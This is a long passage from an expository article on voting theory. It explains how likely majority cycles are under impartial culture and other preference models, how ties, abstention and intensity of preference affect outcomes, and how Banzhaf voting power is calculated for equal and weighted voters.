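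| Share of voters who rank each alternative second | Cycle |
|---|---|
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% (IC) | 8.8% |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 8.7% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 7.7% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 5.7% |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 4.1% |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0% |

The probability of a cycle barely changes near IC, and even when 60% of voters rank the same alternative second, it falls by only about a percentage point. It reaches zero when some alternative is never second. If every voter puts B either first or last, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers C to B. B therefore beats both of the others or loses to both, so no cycle is possible.

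These figures also show that the way a culture departs from uniformity matters more than the size of the departure. A common measure of concentration, which Gehrlein and Lepelley take from Abrams (1976), is the sum of the squared probabilities of the six rankings. It equals 0.1667 under IC and would be 1 if all voters had the same ranking. The perturbed culture with θ = 0.02 has a sum of 0.1670, almost the same as IC, yet its cycles disappear as the electorate grows. The dual culture in which 80% of voters rank the same alternative second has a sum of 0.33 and still produces cycles in 5.7% of elections. Gehrlein and Lepelley report that more concentrated cultures tend to have fewer cycles, but that the relationship weakens as the number of voters grows. The theorems above explain why, since in a large electorate the chance of a cycle depends almost entirely on which pairs are tied and which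 alternatives have the advantage in the other pairs.

### Is impartial culture the worst case?

Within dual cultures, IC gives the highest probability of a cycle. This is because the three quantities 1 − 4p₁, 1 − 4p₂ and 1 − 4p₃ always add up to one, and the sum of their arcsines is smallest when all three equal 1/3, as they do under IC. Tsetlin and colleagues extend this result to every pairwise-tied culture with three alternatives, including those in which voters may be indifferent. Combined with their theorem on cultures that aren't tied, this result implies that IC maximises the probability of a cycle among all three-alternative cultures whose own majority preferences are transitive.

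They conclude that any deviation from IC, realistic or not, makes cycles less likely. The theorem supports this only when there are three alternatives, the electorate grows without limit, and the culture has no built-in cycle. A loop such as the one with two ties above counts as a built-in cycle.

Tsetlin and colleagues themselves show why the electorate has to be large. Take a culture in which ABC has probability 1/2 + 2ε, CAB and BCA each have probability 1/4 − ε, and the other rankings never occur. A voter prefers A to B with probability just over 3/4, and B to C with the same probability, so in a moderately large electorate A almost certainly beats B and B almost certainly beats C. A voter prefers A to C with probability 1/2 + 2ε, which makes the culture transitive. But if ε is small enough, C still beats A with probability close to one half, and this creates a cycle. The probability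 of a cycle is therefore also close to one half, more than five times the maximum for an unlimited electorate.

With ε = 0.00001 and a million voters, for example, A's expected margin over C is 40 votes and the standard deviation is 1,000, so a cycle occurs about 48% of the time. The probability tends to zero as the electorate grows, but the expected margin equals the standard deviation only at 625 million voters. A transitive culture therefore doesn't guarantee that cycles are unlikely in a given electorate, because a narrow gap on one pair can leave the majority on that pair almost equally likely to go either way at any realistic size. Cycles are less likely in small committees in this example, because chance can also reverse the other two majorities. With three voters and a negligible ε, the probability is 3/16, or 18.8%, which is still well above the 5.6% under IC.

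Much worse cultures exist if we drop the requirement of transitivity. Sauermann proves that one of them gives the lowest possible probability of a Condorcet winner for any number of alternatives and any odd number of voters. In this culture, the m alternatives form a circle, and each voter's ranking starts at one of them, chosen with probability 1/m, and continues round the circle in the same direction. For three alternatives, the possible rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. Three voters then produce a cycle whenever their rankings all differ, which has probability 6/27 = 2/9, or 22.2%. This is four times the probability under IC, which is 1/18. Buckley had proved the case of three voters and three alternatives in 1975.

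To see why this culture is so bad, compare an alternative with its predecessor on the circle. Only voters who rank the alternative first prefer it to its predecessor, so it can be the Condorcet winner only if a majority ranks it first. In any culture whatsoever, an alternative that most voters rank first is a Condorcet winner. Sauermann's culture has no others, and it spreads first places as evenly as possible. With 2k − 1 voters, the probability of a Condorcet winner is therefore the probability that some alternative gets at least k first places:

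m^(−(2k−2)) × Σ C(2k − 1, ℓ) × (m − 1)^ℓ, summed over ℓ from 0 to k − 1.

This is 3.0% for three voters and 100 alternatives, compared with about 28% under IC. It is below 0.1% for 101 voters and three alternatives, compared with about 91% under IC.

Gehrlein argued in 2002 that balanced preferences, including IC, give a lower bound on the probability of a Condorcet winner in more general settings. Sauermann's culture is a counterexample. It treats the alternatives symmetrically, since each is equally likely to occupy any position, but it is far from balanced on neighbouring pairs. Each alternative is preferred to the next one on the circle with probability (m − 1)/m, which builds in a cycle despite the symmetry.

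For more than three alternatives, Tsetlin and colleagues conjecture that IC is still the worst transitive case, but consider a proof intractable. One of their arguments is that relabelling the alternatives doesn't change the probability of a cycle, so we might expect the probability to be highest at a culture that relabelling also leaves unchanged. IC is the only such culture with strict rankings. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a symmetric problem can have several asymmetric solutions.

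With four alternatives, we can derive part of the conjecture from the theorem for three. Suppose every pair is tied in the culture and the electorate is large. A cycle through all four alternatives contains two cycles of three. The only other patterns with a cycle contain one cycle of three, and the fourth alternative either beats all three or loses to all three. These two patterns are equally likely, as under IC, so the expected number of three-alternative cycles is twice the probability that there is no Condorcet winner. Each of the four triples cycles with probability at most 8.77%, so the probability of no Condorcet winner is at most 17.55%, which is the IC figure. If some pairs aren't tied but the culture is transitive, fewer alternatives compete for first place and the bound still holds.

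This doesn't settle the conjecture even for four alternatives. The conjecture concerns the probability of any cycle, including one below a Condorcet winner, and that probability also depends on how often all four alternatives form a single cycle. The results for separate triples don't determine how often that happens.

*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) gives what it calls an asymptotic answer: under IC, the probability of a cycle does not tend to zero, and no culture gives a probability of a higher order of magnitude. Some transitive culture could still have a probability slightly above IC's. Sauermann still described the extension as a conjecture in 2022, and no proof or counterexample appears to have followed.

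### Rankings that cluster, and voters who differ

The perturbed culture treats every ranking except the reference as equally likely. The *Mallows model* instead makes rankings less likely the further they are from a central one. The distance is the number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed to turn one ranking into the other, and each swap multiplies the probability by a factor φ between 0 and 1. When φ = 1, the model is IC. When φ = 1/2 and the central ranking is ABC, BAC and ACB are half as likely as ABC, and CBA, which is three swaps away, is an eighth as likely.

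Alternatives that are far apart in the central ranking are easier to separate than neighbours. In this example, a voter prefers A to B with probability 66.7% and A to C with probability 76.2%. The main threat to A in a large electorate is therefore to lose to B. Caizergues and colleagues show that for three alternatives and an odd number of voters n, the probability that A fails to be the Condorcet winner is approximately

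√(2/(πn)) × φ^((n+1)/2) / (1 − φ) × (2/(1 + φ))^n.

With φ = 1/2 and 101 voters, this is about 0.03%. Most of these failures are not cycles, since B usually beats C as well and wins outright. Apart from slowly changing factors, the expression shrinks like (1 − g²)^(n/2), where g = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) is the probability that a voter prefers A to B minus the probability that they prefer B to A. This is the same rate as in the bound for the perturbed culture, with g in place of θ. The number of voters needed to make these failures rare again depends on the square of the narrowest relevant gap.

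All of this assumes that every voter draws from the same culture. Xia drops that assumption using *smoothed analysis*, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed to explain why some algorithms run quickly in practice despite being slow in the worst case. For each voter, an adversary chooses a probability distribution over rankings from a permitted set, trying to make a paradox as likely as possible. The voters then draw their rankings independently. Every permitted distribution gives each ranking at least a fixed positive probability, so the adversary can influence a voter's ranking but not determine it.

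An electorate made up of different groups behaves on average like a mixture of the permitted distributions, so whether cycles persist depends on these mixtures. If no mixture contains a cycle, even one that relies on ties, the probability of a cycle falls exponentially with the number of voters, whatever the adversary does. If some mixture does contain one, the adversary can keep the probability above a fixed positive level in arbitrarily large electorates. Intermediate rates of decline, such as in proportion to 1/√n, do not occur.

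Suppose each voter follows a perturbed culture with θ = 0.02, but an adversary picks the reference ranking separately for each voter. If all voters shared any one of these distributions, a cycle would be unlikely in a large electorate. But if the adversary assigns ABC, BCA and CAB to a third of the electorate each, A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, all by an expected two thirds of a percentage point. In an electorate of a million, each expected lead is 6,667 votes and the standard deviation is about 1,000, so a cycle is almost certain. If every reference ranking must instead put A first, A's expected margin over each rival is 2% of the electorate whatever else the adversary chooses. The probability of a cycle among three alternatives then falls exponentially as the electorate grows, even if B and C are tied.

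The same reasoning applies to any permitted set of distributions that stays the same when the alternatives are relabelled. Mixing all the relabelled versions of a distribution equally gives the uniform distribution, so IC is always among the mixtures and cycles can persist. One example is a Mallows model in which the adversary chooses the central rankings. The result for a single central ranking therefore depends on voters sharing that ranking, not only on each voter's opinions being clustered.

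The guarantee against cycles also covers opinions that shift together, even though the voters draw their rankings independently. It holds for every choice of distributions from the permitted set, so it still holds if a common event selects the distributions at random from that set.

Unlike cycles, exact ties between alternatives always become rare as the electorate grows. If no mixture ties a given pair, the probability of a tie on that pair falls exponentially. If some mixture does, the adversary can slow the decline to the order of 1/√n, as under IC. Ties become rare because they require a margin of exactly zero, whereas a cycle requires only that three margins have the right signs, which a share of outcomes near a perfect balance will always satisfy. Each further exact condition makes the event rarer. The probability that two alternatives tie with each other and lose to no other alternative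 is at most of order n^(−1/2), and for three such alternatives it is at most of order n^(−3/2). Multiplying the electorate by 100 therefore divides the first bound by ten and the second by a thousand.

Ties also lie behind another impossibility that Xia analyses. Two voters with opposite preferences between two alternatives are enough to show that no rule can treat all voters alike, treat all alternatives alike and always choose a single winner. With three alternatives, the unavoidable failures come from tallies that stay the same when A, B and C trade places in rotation. In such tallies, ABC, BCA and CAB have equal numbers of voters, as do ACB, CBA and BAC, which gives four independent equations. If IC is among the mixtures, the highest failure probability the adversary can force on the best rule is of order 1/n². If no mixture is symmetric enough to produce such tallies, the best rules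 fail with exponentially small probability.

*Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) applies a slightly more restricted version of the method to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for ranking three or more alternatives can satisfy a few apparently reasonable conditions in every profile. It finds that random noise resolves the conflict between these conditions with high probability. It also formulates a slightly stronger version of the theorem but leaves open whether noise is enough to resolve the conflict there.

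## Voters who are indifferent or nearly so

"Indifference" can mean three things in voting theory. A voter may rank two alternatives as equal. An electorate may be evenly split on every pair, as in the pairwise-tied cultures ("cultures of indifference") of the last section. Or a voter may have a preference but care little about it. Ties within rankings make cycles rarer but don't eliminate them, while weak preferences can either magnify a small shared bias or leave voters almost equally likely to favor either alternative. How much voters care also affects whether the majority's choice is best for the group.

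### Ties within a ranking

Three alternatives have 13 weak orders. In the table, parentheses enclose tied alternatives, so A(BC) means that A comes first and B and C tie for last.

| Kind | Weak orders |
|---|---|
| No ties | ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA |
| Tie for last place | A(BC), B(AC), C(AB) |
| Tie for first place | (AB)C, (AC)B, (BC)A |
| All tied | (ABC) |

In *Condorcet Winners and the Paradox of Voting*, Jones, Radcliff and colleagues (1995) simulated electorates in which each voter draws one of these weak orders at random with equal probability. With 1,000,001 voters, the probability of a cycle was 0.056, compared with 0.088 under impartial culture. According to Tsetlin and colleagues, Jones and colleagues argued that allowing ties brings the theory closer to experience, since real elections seldom seem to produce cycles.

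We can obtain nearly the same figure without a simulation. Score a voter +1 for preferring A to B, −1 for preferring B to A and 0 for a tie, and score A against C in the same way. Of the 13 weak orders, six give the two scores the same sign, two give them opposite signs and five make at least one score zero. The average product is therefore (6 − 2)/13 = 4/13. Three of the 13 tie A with B, so each score has variance 10/13, and the correlation between the scores is 4/10 = 0.4. Under IC it is 1/3. (The −1/3 in the earlier derivation has the opposite sign because it scored the pairs in the direction of the cycle.)

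In a large electorate, A wins both contests with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), where ρ is this correlation. Any of the three alternatives can be the Condorcet winner, so the probability of a cycle is

c = 1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(ρ).

For ρ = 1/3 this is Guilbaud's 8.77%, and for ρ = 0.4 it is 5.35%. In a run of 10,000 elections, sampling error alone would often produce a gap as large as the one between 5.35% and the simulated 5.6%.

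Fishburn and Gehrlein had solved a more general case in 1980, fifteen years before the simulation. Gehrlein and Valognes, in *Condorcet Efficiency*, restate their formula. Let k₁ be the probability that a voter has a strict ranking and k₂ the probability that a voter ties exactly two alternatives, with all six weak orders of each kind equally likely. The correlation is then

ρ = (k₁ + k₂)/(3k₁ + 2k₂).

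The table shows the effect of replacing strict rankings with rankings that contain one tie.

| Share of voters who tie two alternatives | Correlation | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (IC) | 0.333 | 8.8% |
| 25% | 0.364 | 7.2% |
| 50% | 0.400 | 5.4% |
| 75% | 0.444 | 3.0% |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0% |

The last row holds because a voter who ties exactly two of the three alternatives sorts them into an upper and a lower group. A's margin over B is then the number of voters who put A in the upper group minus the number who put B there. Majority rule therefore ranks the alternatives by how many voters put each in the upper group, so majority preferences cannot form a cycle. This is true of any electorate made up of such voters, however small it is and however lopsided its opinions.

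Voters who are indifferent among all three alternatives do not affect the limiting probability of a cycle. They add zero to every margin, so an electorate of a million with 900,000 such voters behaves like one of 100,000, and under IC the probability of a cycle is almost the same with 100,000 voters who have preferences as with a million. In the formula, the share of indifferent voters reduces k₁ and k₂ in the same proportion, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Indifferent voters do matter when the culture is tilted, because the tilt of the last section begins to outweigh random variation at about 1/θ² voters, counting only those who have a preference.

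Gehrlein and Valognes also consider a ballot that requires a strict ranking. If voters break their ties at random, each of the six strict rankings again has probability 1/6, and the probability of a cycle returns to 8.77%. The extra cycles occur because the ballots record preferences that the voters do not have.

Ties have a similar effect when all tallies, rather than all profiles, are equally likely. *Condorcet efficiency of general weighted scoring rules under IAC* (Diss, Kamwa and colleagues, 2021) extends IAC to the 12 weak orders that express some preference. In a large electorate, the probability of a Condorcet winner rises from 93.75% to 95.7%, so the probability of a cycle falls from 6.25% to 4.3%. Adding wholly indifferent voters again doesn't change these probabilities.

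### Small committees

In small groups, ties within rankings often produce ties between alternatives. An odd number of voters can't split evenly on a pair if all of them have strict rankings, but they can if some are indifferent.

With three voters and 13 equally likely weak orders, there are 13³ = 2,197 profiles. Only 12 of them (0.5%) are cycles, compared with 5.6% under IC. However, one alternative strictly beats both others in just 1,458 profiles (66.4%), compared with 94.4% under IC. In almost all the remaining profiles, a tied contest prevents any alternative from being a Condorcet winner.

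Under IC, small committees are the most likely to have a Condorcet winner. Jones and colleagues conclude that, with weak orders, small committees are instead the most likely to lack one, and mass elections with few alternatives are the least likely. Tied contests can explain the reversal. They become rare as the electorate grows, so indifference eventually makes a Condorcet winner more likely than it is under IC. For the uniform distribution over 13 weak orders, a normal approximation gives a crossover of about 400 voters. This agrees with the simulations, in which highly indifferent electorates had a Condorcet winner more often once there were more than 501 voters. A committee estimating how often majority rule will fail to pick a winner therefore has to count ties separately from cycles, especially since a chair's casting vote can settle a tie but not a cycle.

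### Why ties cannot make cycles more likely

Tsetlin and colleagues proved that no pairwise-tied culture on three alternatives produces more cycles in a large electorate than IC does, even if voters can be indifferent between alternatives. The only other such cultures that reach this maximum are mixtures of IC and complete indifference.

Ties cannot raise the probability, as can be shown by multiplying a voter's scores in each alternative's two contests, where a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. For a voter with ABC, A wins both contests, so its product is +1. B loses one and wins one, giving −1, and C loses both, giving +1, so the three products total 1. For a voter with A(BC), A's product is +1, and B and C each have a product of 0 because they tie with each other, so the total is again 1. The same holds for every weak order except complete indifference. The three average products therefore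 add up to 1 in any such culture if wholly indifferent voters are left out.

Ties cannot change that sum, but they reduce the variance of the margins. A correlation is an average product divided by two standard deviations, so smaller variances make positive correlations larger. The arcsine formula for dual cultures still applies with these correlations, so larger correlations make cycles rarer. The probability of a cycle is again highest when there are no ties and all three correlations equal 1/3. If one of the average products is negative, ties push that correlation further below zero, but Tsetlin and colleagues show that the other two correlations more than offset this.

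This result weakens the case that ties explain why cycles are rare in practice. Many other departures from IC also make cycles less likely, so Tsetlin and colleagues argue that a lower figure is by itself weak evidence of how people actually vote. The effect of ties is also smaller than that of bias. In a large electorate, replacing six strict rankings with 13 weak orders removes about two fifths of the cycles, whereas a slight tilt towards one strict ranking removes practically all of them.

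### Voters who stay at home

Wholly indifferent voters who abstain do not change any margin. Abstentions by other voters can change the outcome, even when they are unrelated to how those voters rank the alternatives. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2018), in *The Significant Impact of Abstentions on Election Outcomes*, assume that each voter under IC votes with the same probability α, independently of everything else.

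An abstaining voter scores zero on every pair. Abstention multiplies the variances and the average products by the same factor α, so the correlation stays at 1/3 and majorities among the participants cycle 8.77% of the time, as at full turnout. But the participants may favour a different alternative from the electorate as a whole.

With two alternatives and 50% turnout, the margin among absent voters is independent of the margin among participants and typically just as large. Counting the absent voters would reverse the result if their margin were larger and favored the other alternative, which happens a quarter of the time. With three alternatives, the result can change in more ways. The table gives the probability that the participants have the same Condorcet winner as the full electorate, assuming the full electorate has one.

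| Turnout | IC | IAC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42.4% | 34.8% |
| 30% | 52.9% | 45.6% |
| 50% | 61.9% | 63.1% |
| 70% | 71.3% | 81.6% |
| 90% | 83.7% | 94.9% |

Gehrlein and Lepelley find these numbers disturbing because turnout in the 2014 American elections was only 36.7%. The IC column, however, depends on every contest being close to a tie. In the perturbed culture with θ = 0.02 and a million voters, the expected margin on each pair in a random half of the electorate would be 10,000 votes, with a standard deviation of about 700. That half would practically always have the same Condorcet winner as the full electorate.

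The low figures in the IAC column at low turnout have a different cause, which is unequal turnout between groups of voters. Gehrlein and Lepelley describe these figures as a surprising effect of dependence among voters. But their model makes every combination of a full tally and a participating tally equally likely, given the turnout rate, so one group may vote in large numbers while another stays at home. If the participants were a random sample of a large IAC electorate, their opinions would divide almost exactly as the whole electorate's do, and the two winners would nearly always agree. When turnout is close to zero in the model, the participants' tally has almost no connection with the full one, and the probability of agreement falls to 5/16, the chance under IAC that any particular alternative is a Condorcet winner.

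### Weak preferences

People with little at stake seem more likely to abstain than people who care a great deal, so to study this we need a model of how much voters care. In one illustrative model, a voter's utility from A minus their utility from B equals b, which is the same for all voters, plus a personal term. The personal terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability that a voter prefers A is then Φ(b/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

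If A has a shared advantage of b = 0.01 and voters' personal differences have standard deviation σ = 1, a voter prefers A with probability 50.4%. If σ shrinks to 0.1, the probability rises to 54.0%. The typical voter now cares much less about the outcome but is more likely to prefer A, because personal differences are less likely to outweigh the shared advantage. A's expected margin equals its standard deviation at about 15,700 voters when σ = 1, but at only about 160 when σ = 0.1. If b shrank in the same proportion as σ, these results would not change, since a vote records only the sign of the utility difference.

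Suppose instead that every voter's *probability* of preferring A is close to one half, say 50.04%. In an electorate of 10,000, A then wins about 53% of the time, close to the coin flip of IC, but the lean begins to outweigh random variation at about 1.6 million voters. Whether the coin-flip model applies therefore depends on what "nearly indifferent" means. Utility differences concentrated near zero magnify the effect of a shared bias of fixed size, whereas voting probabilities concentrated near one half keep the result close to a coin flip until the electorate is large enough for the lean to matter. Even a small bias has a large effect on the chance that a single vote is decisive (see the section on voting power with a favoured alternative).

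If voters in the same illustration, with b = 0.01 and σ = 1, vote only when their utility difference is larger than 1 in either direction, about 68% abstain. Among those who vote, A's expected share rises from 50.4% to 50.8%, and the number of eligible voters at which the expected margin equals its standard deviation falls from 15,700 to about 13,600. If the same number of people abstained at random, the required number would rise to about 50,000. Losing two thirds of the voters therefore makes the result slightly more reliable if those who care least abstain, but much less reliable if abstention is random.

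### When the minority cares more

Majority rule gives a mild preference as much weight as a strong one. Suppose a group must choose between a reform and the status quo. Those who favour the reform would gain G each on average, and those who oppose it would lose L each on average. If k of the n voters favour it, the reform increases total welfare when kG is greater than (n − k)L, which means that the share in favour must exceed

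L/(L + G).

If gains and losses are equally large on average, the best threshold for passing a reform is one half, which is majority rule. If 60 voters would gain 1 each and 40 would lose 3 each, a simple majority passes the reform even though total welfare falls by 60. The best threshold here is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, under which the reform would fail. With 80 in favour and 20 against, the reform would raise total welfare by 20 and pass at that threshold.

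Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, prove that this threshold is best when all voters' gains and losses are independent draws from the same distribution. They compare it with every rule that treats voters alike and gives them no reason to lie, including rules that let voters report how strongly they feel. If reporting stronger feelings brought more influence, voters would exaggerate, so a rule that gives them no reason to lie cannot, on average, reward strength of feeling.

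The threshold does not depend on how likely voters are to favour the reform. A proposal that each voter supports with probability 0.7 should be decided by the same rule as one supported with probability 0.5, provided that the average gain and loss are the same. A tilt in what people prefer, which removes nearly all cycles, therefore leaves the case for majority rule intact, but a difference in how much the two sides care undermines it.

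The result goes back to Douglas Rae, who in 1969 compared voting rules by what an individual could expect from them before knowing which side they would be on. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) recounts how Taylor, Badger, Curtis and Schofield generalised his work. The Rae-Taylor theorem, as it is often called, states that if gains and losses are symmetric, simple majority gives the highest total welfare among rules that require a fixed share of votes, even if some voters are more likely than others to support the status quo. Rae also saw that asymmetric stakes, which he called "positional preferences", could make a different threshold optimal. Buchanan and Tullock had already argued in 1962 that institutions should take account of how strongly citizens feel, according to *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*.

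These early proofs assumed that people vote independently, but Schmitz and Tröger note that an argument by Barberà and Jackson (2004) works without that assumption when everyone has the same stake. If each voter gains or loses exactly one unit, total welfare is the number of supporters minus the number of opponents, so the majority's side is better in every possible tally. Unlike the probability of a cycle, this conclusion does not depend on preferences being equally likely or independent.

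Schmitz and Tröger also study a problem that a higher threshold for reform cannot solve. Their model treats the two alternatives alike, but voters in the minority may care more, whichever side that is. Suppose that whenever three voters split two to one, the two care by 1 unit each and the one by 3. The majority's choice then leaves the group one unit worse off than the minority's would. Tossing a coin on split votes halves the expected loss. They prove that the best rule in such cases, among those under which each voter does best by voting honestly whatever others do, is to toss a coin unless the majority is large enough.

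Letting the minority win all split votes would be better still, but it could tempt voters to misstate their preferences. Schmitz and Tröger construct a three-voter example in which such a rule works, though they consider it fragile. The rule chooses the alternative that an odd number of voters prefer, and each voter's beliefs about the others give them a reason to vote honestly. Schmitz and Tröger also show that ordinary majority rule remains best when preferences are independent, or when they are positively related, meaning that a voter who strongly favours an alternative has more reason to expect that others favour it too. For example, preferences on defence spending are positively related when a military threat may arise.

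When rule-makers know in advance that certain voters have more at stake, the obvious remedy is to give those voters more weight. Barberà and Jackson (2006) derive the best weights for representatives of whole populations, a case discussed again under voting by district. If all voters must have equal weight, Azrieli and colleagues show that asking about intensity can help after all, provided there are at least three voters. In their example, two voters each stand to gain 10 or lose 100, a third stands to gain or lose 1, and each voter is equally likely to gain or lose. The best rule that only counts votes requires unanimity, because a lone opponent will probably be someone who loses 100. The expected total welfare under this rule is 2.625.

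A rule that also passes the reform when two voters report +10 and one reports −1 raises this to 5. To keep voters honest, the rule needs some odd provisions, such as passing the reform when all three report a loss of 100. Honest voters would never produce that combination, but the provision stops the low-stakes voter from gaining by exaggeration. The rule works only if everyone knows how the stakes are distributed. If honest reporting must be each voter's best choice whatever the others do, rules that use intensity lose their advantage.

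Voluntary turnout can also partly reflect how strongly voters care, without anyone reporting a number. In *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, Krishna and Morgan show that when voting is costly and voluntary, simple majority rule chooses the alternative with the higher total welfare in large elections, because people with more at stake are more willing to bear the cost. If turnout were proportional to stakes, the 40 opponents in the example above would cast twice as many votes in total as the 60 supporters and would defeat the reform under majority rule. A higher threshold would then count their intensity a second time. Krishna and Morgan calculate that a two-thirds requirement gives the preferences of the protected side four times as much weight as those of the other side. The 75% threshold is therefore right for the example only if everyone votes or if turnout is unrelated to stakes.

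## Voting power when every vote is a fair coin flip

A vote is *decisive* if, given how everyone else votes, the proposal passes when this voter votes yes and fails when this voter votes no. The *Banzhaf measure* of a voter's power is the probability that their vote is decisive when all the other votes are independent fair coin flips, which is impartial culture with two alternatives. Under simple majority rule with a million voters, this probability is about 0.08%.

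Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, define a voter's power as the probability that the proposal passes if the voter says yes minus the probability that it passes if the voter says no, with the distribution of the other votes held fixed. Holding that distribution fixed separates the voter's influence on the outcome from what their vote reveals about the other votes. If neighbours tend to agree, one person's yes vote is a sign that the others probably voted yes too, but it did not cause them to.

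### The chance of an even split

With an odd number of voters and simple majority rule, a vote is decisive exactly when the other N voters split evenly. They can vote in 2^N equally likely ways, and in C(N, N/2) of these there are as many yes votes as no votes. The probability of a decisive vote is therefore

C(N, N/2) / 2^N.

In a three-person committee, the other two voters split evenly in two cases out of four, so each member has power 1/2. In a five-person committee, the other four split evenly in 6 cases out of 16, so each member's power falls to 37.5%.

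For large N, Stirling's formula, m! ≈ √(2πm) × (m/e)^m, gives a simple approximation. C(N, N/2) is N! divided by the square of (N/2)!. The formula turns N! into √(2πN) × (N/e)^N and the square of (N/2)! into πN × (N/2e)^N. Their ratio is 2^N × √(2πN)/(πN), and dividing by 2^N leaves

√(2/(πN)).

| Other voters | Exact probability | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56.4% |
| 8 | 27.3% | 28.2% |
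| 100 | 7.96% | 7.98% |
| 10,000 | 0.798% | 0.798% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0798% | 0.0798% |

When the electorate grows a hundredfold, a voter's chance of deciding the outcome falls only by a factor of ten. An even split is always the most likely count, but its probability shrinks as more nearby counts become plausible. Random variation in the count grows only as √N, so a hundred times as many voters means ten times as many plausible counts, each with about a tenth of the probability.

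If the number of voters is even, the other voters cannot split evenly, but one vote can still turn a defeat into a tie or a tie into a win. When a coin toss settles ties, Gelman and colleagues count each of these cases as half a decisive vote. A voter in an electorate of 100 then has exactly the same power as one in an electorate of 101.

### Unequal weights

In some bodies, members cast different numbers of votes. To find a member's power, we list every way the others could vote and calculate the share of those cases in which the member is decisive.

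Gelman and colleagues give the example of four members with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. The total is 29, so a proposal needs 15 to pass. For each member, the other three can vote in eight ways.

| Member's votes | Possible yes totals from the others | Totals at which the member is decisive | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 11, 15, 17 | 6, 8, 9, 11 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 0, 2, 6, 8, 12, 14, 18, 20 | 6, 8, 12, 14 | 1/2 |
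| 6 | 0, 2, 9, 11, 12, 14, 21, 23 | 9, 11, 12, 14 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 27 | none | 0 |

The fourth member can change the outcome only if the others cast exactly 13 or 14 votes in favour, which they cannot do. Any two of the first three members can pass a proposal, and none of them can do so with only the fourth member's help. The rule is therefore equivalent to giving the first three members one vote each and the fourth none, so the member with 12 votes has no more power than the member with 6.

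Power also depends on the threshold. If proposals needed 17 votes instead of 15, the members with 9 and 6 votes could no longer pass one together without anyone else, but they could with the fourth member. The four members' powers would then be 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8.

From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had no voting power under the main voting rule of the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes, so Luxembourg could be decisive only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour. This was impossible because each of the others had an even number of votes. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, put France's power at 5/16, Belgium's at 3/16 and Luxembourg's at zero.

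Such anomalies mostly disappear in larger bodies. If there are many members and none dominates, the margin among the others is approximately normal, and a member with weight w has power of about √(2/π) × w/W, where W is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. With n members of weight 1, W is √n and the expression reduces to the rule for a single electorate. Gelman and colleagues find that this approximation is accurate to within 10% for every state in the American Electoral College when each state's bloc of votes goes to one of two candidates at random. In *Banzhaf voting power, random elections, and the Electoral College winner's advantage*, Miller (2011) uses the 1990 allocation of votes to calculate a power of 46.6% for California, which had 54 votes, and 2.3% for a state with three. California had 18 times as many votes and about 20 times as much power. These figures are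 for states as blocs, and the section on voting by district covers the power of citizens within them.

The sum of members' powers varies and can exceed 1, because several members can be decisive in the same vote. If an election with 101 voters ends 51 to 50, all 51 voters on the winning side are decisive. The powers of the 101 voters add up to about 8. A bloc's power can also differ from the sum of its members' powers. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that France, Germany and Belgium had powers adding up to 0.8125 under the 1958 rule, but would have had a power of 0.75 if they had always voted together.

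Many authors nevertheless divide each member's power by the total, which produces the *relative Banzhaf index*. This index can mislead when we compare two rules. Suppose a proposal needs the votes of all three members of a committee. Each member has power 1/4 and a relative index of 1/3. If a fourth member joins and the threshold stays at three votes, no single member can block a proposal, so each original member's power rises to 3/8. However, their relative index falls to 1/4.

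### Power and success

When votes are coin flips, power is directly related to how often a voter ends up on the winning side. Miller gives a short proof. Let P be a voter's power. With probability P, the voter is decisive and therefore on the winning side. With probability 1 − P, the other votes have already settled the result, and the voter's own coin matches it half the time. The chance of being on the winning side is therefore

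P + (1 − P)/2 = 1/2 + P/2.

In the example with weights 12, 9, 6 and 2, each of the first three members is on the winning side 75% of the time and the fourth 50% of the time. A voter is on the winning side 54.0% of the time among 101 voters and 50.04% of the time among a million.

Miller used this identity to correct a simulation by Riggs and colleagues, who generated a million random Electoral College contests and counted how often each state voted for the winner. California did so 729,545 times, but the expected count from the identity, given the state's voting power, is about 733,200. The simulation gave states no credit for the 7,630 contests that ended in a tie. Adding half of these brings California's count to 733,360, which agrees with the identity within sampling error.

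Being on the winning side, or success, doesn't require influence. Luxembourg was on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible divisions of the 1958 Council, although its vote could never change the result. But when every vote is a fair coin flip, influence and success can each be calculated from the other, and both rank voters in the same order. People who want a constitution to give citizens equal influence can therefore use the same measure as people who want it to give them equal chances of getting their way.

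The identity also shows that simple majority rule gives voters the most power on average, because it satisfies the most voters. With nine voters, average power is 27.3% under simple majority, 11.1% if one voter decides everything, and 0.4% if a proposal needs unanimous support.

Felsenthal and Machover show that a member's power can also be read as the most an outsider should pay to control that member's vote. Suppose the outsider will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows the voting rule but nothing about the voters. Controlling a member's vote is then worth that member's power times £1 million. In the four-member example, this is £500,000 for any one of the first three votes and nothing for the fourth.

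The identity requires the voter's own vote to be a fair coin flip, independent of the others, and Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, stresses that common biases or dependence between voters invalidate it. With a lean or shared uncertainty, a voter's influence no longer determines their probability of success, as the next section shows.

### Three routes to the measure

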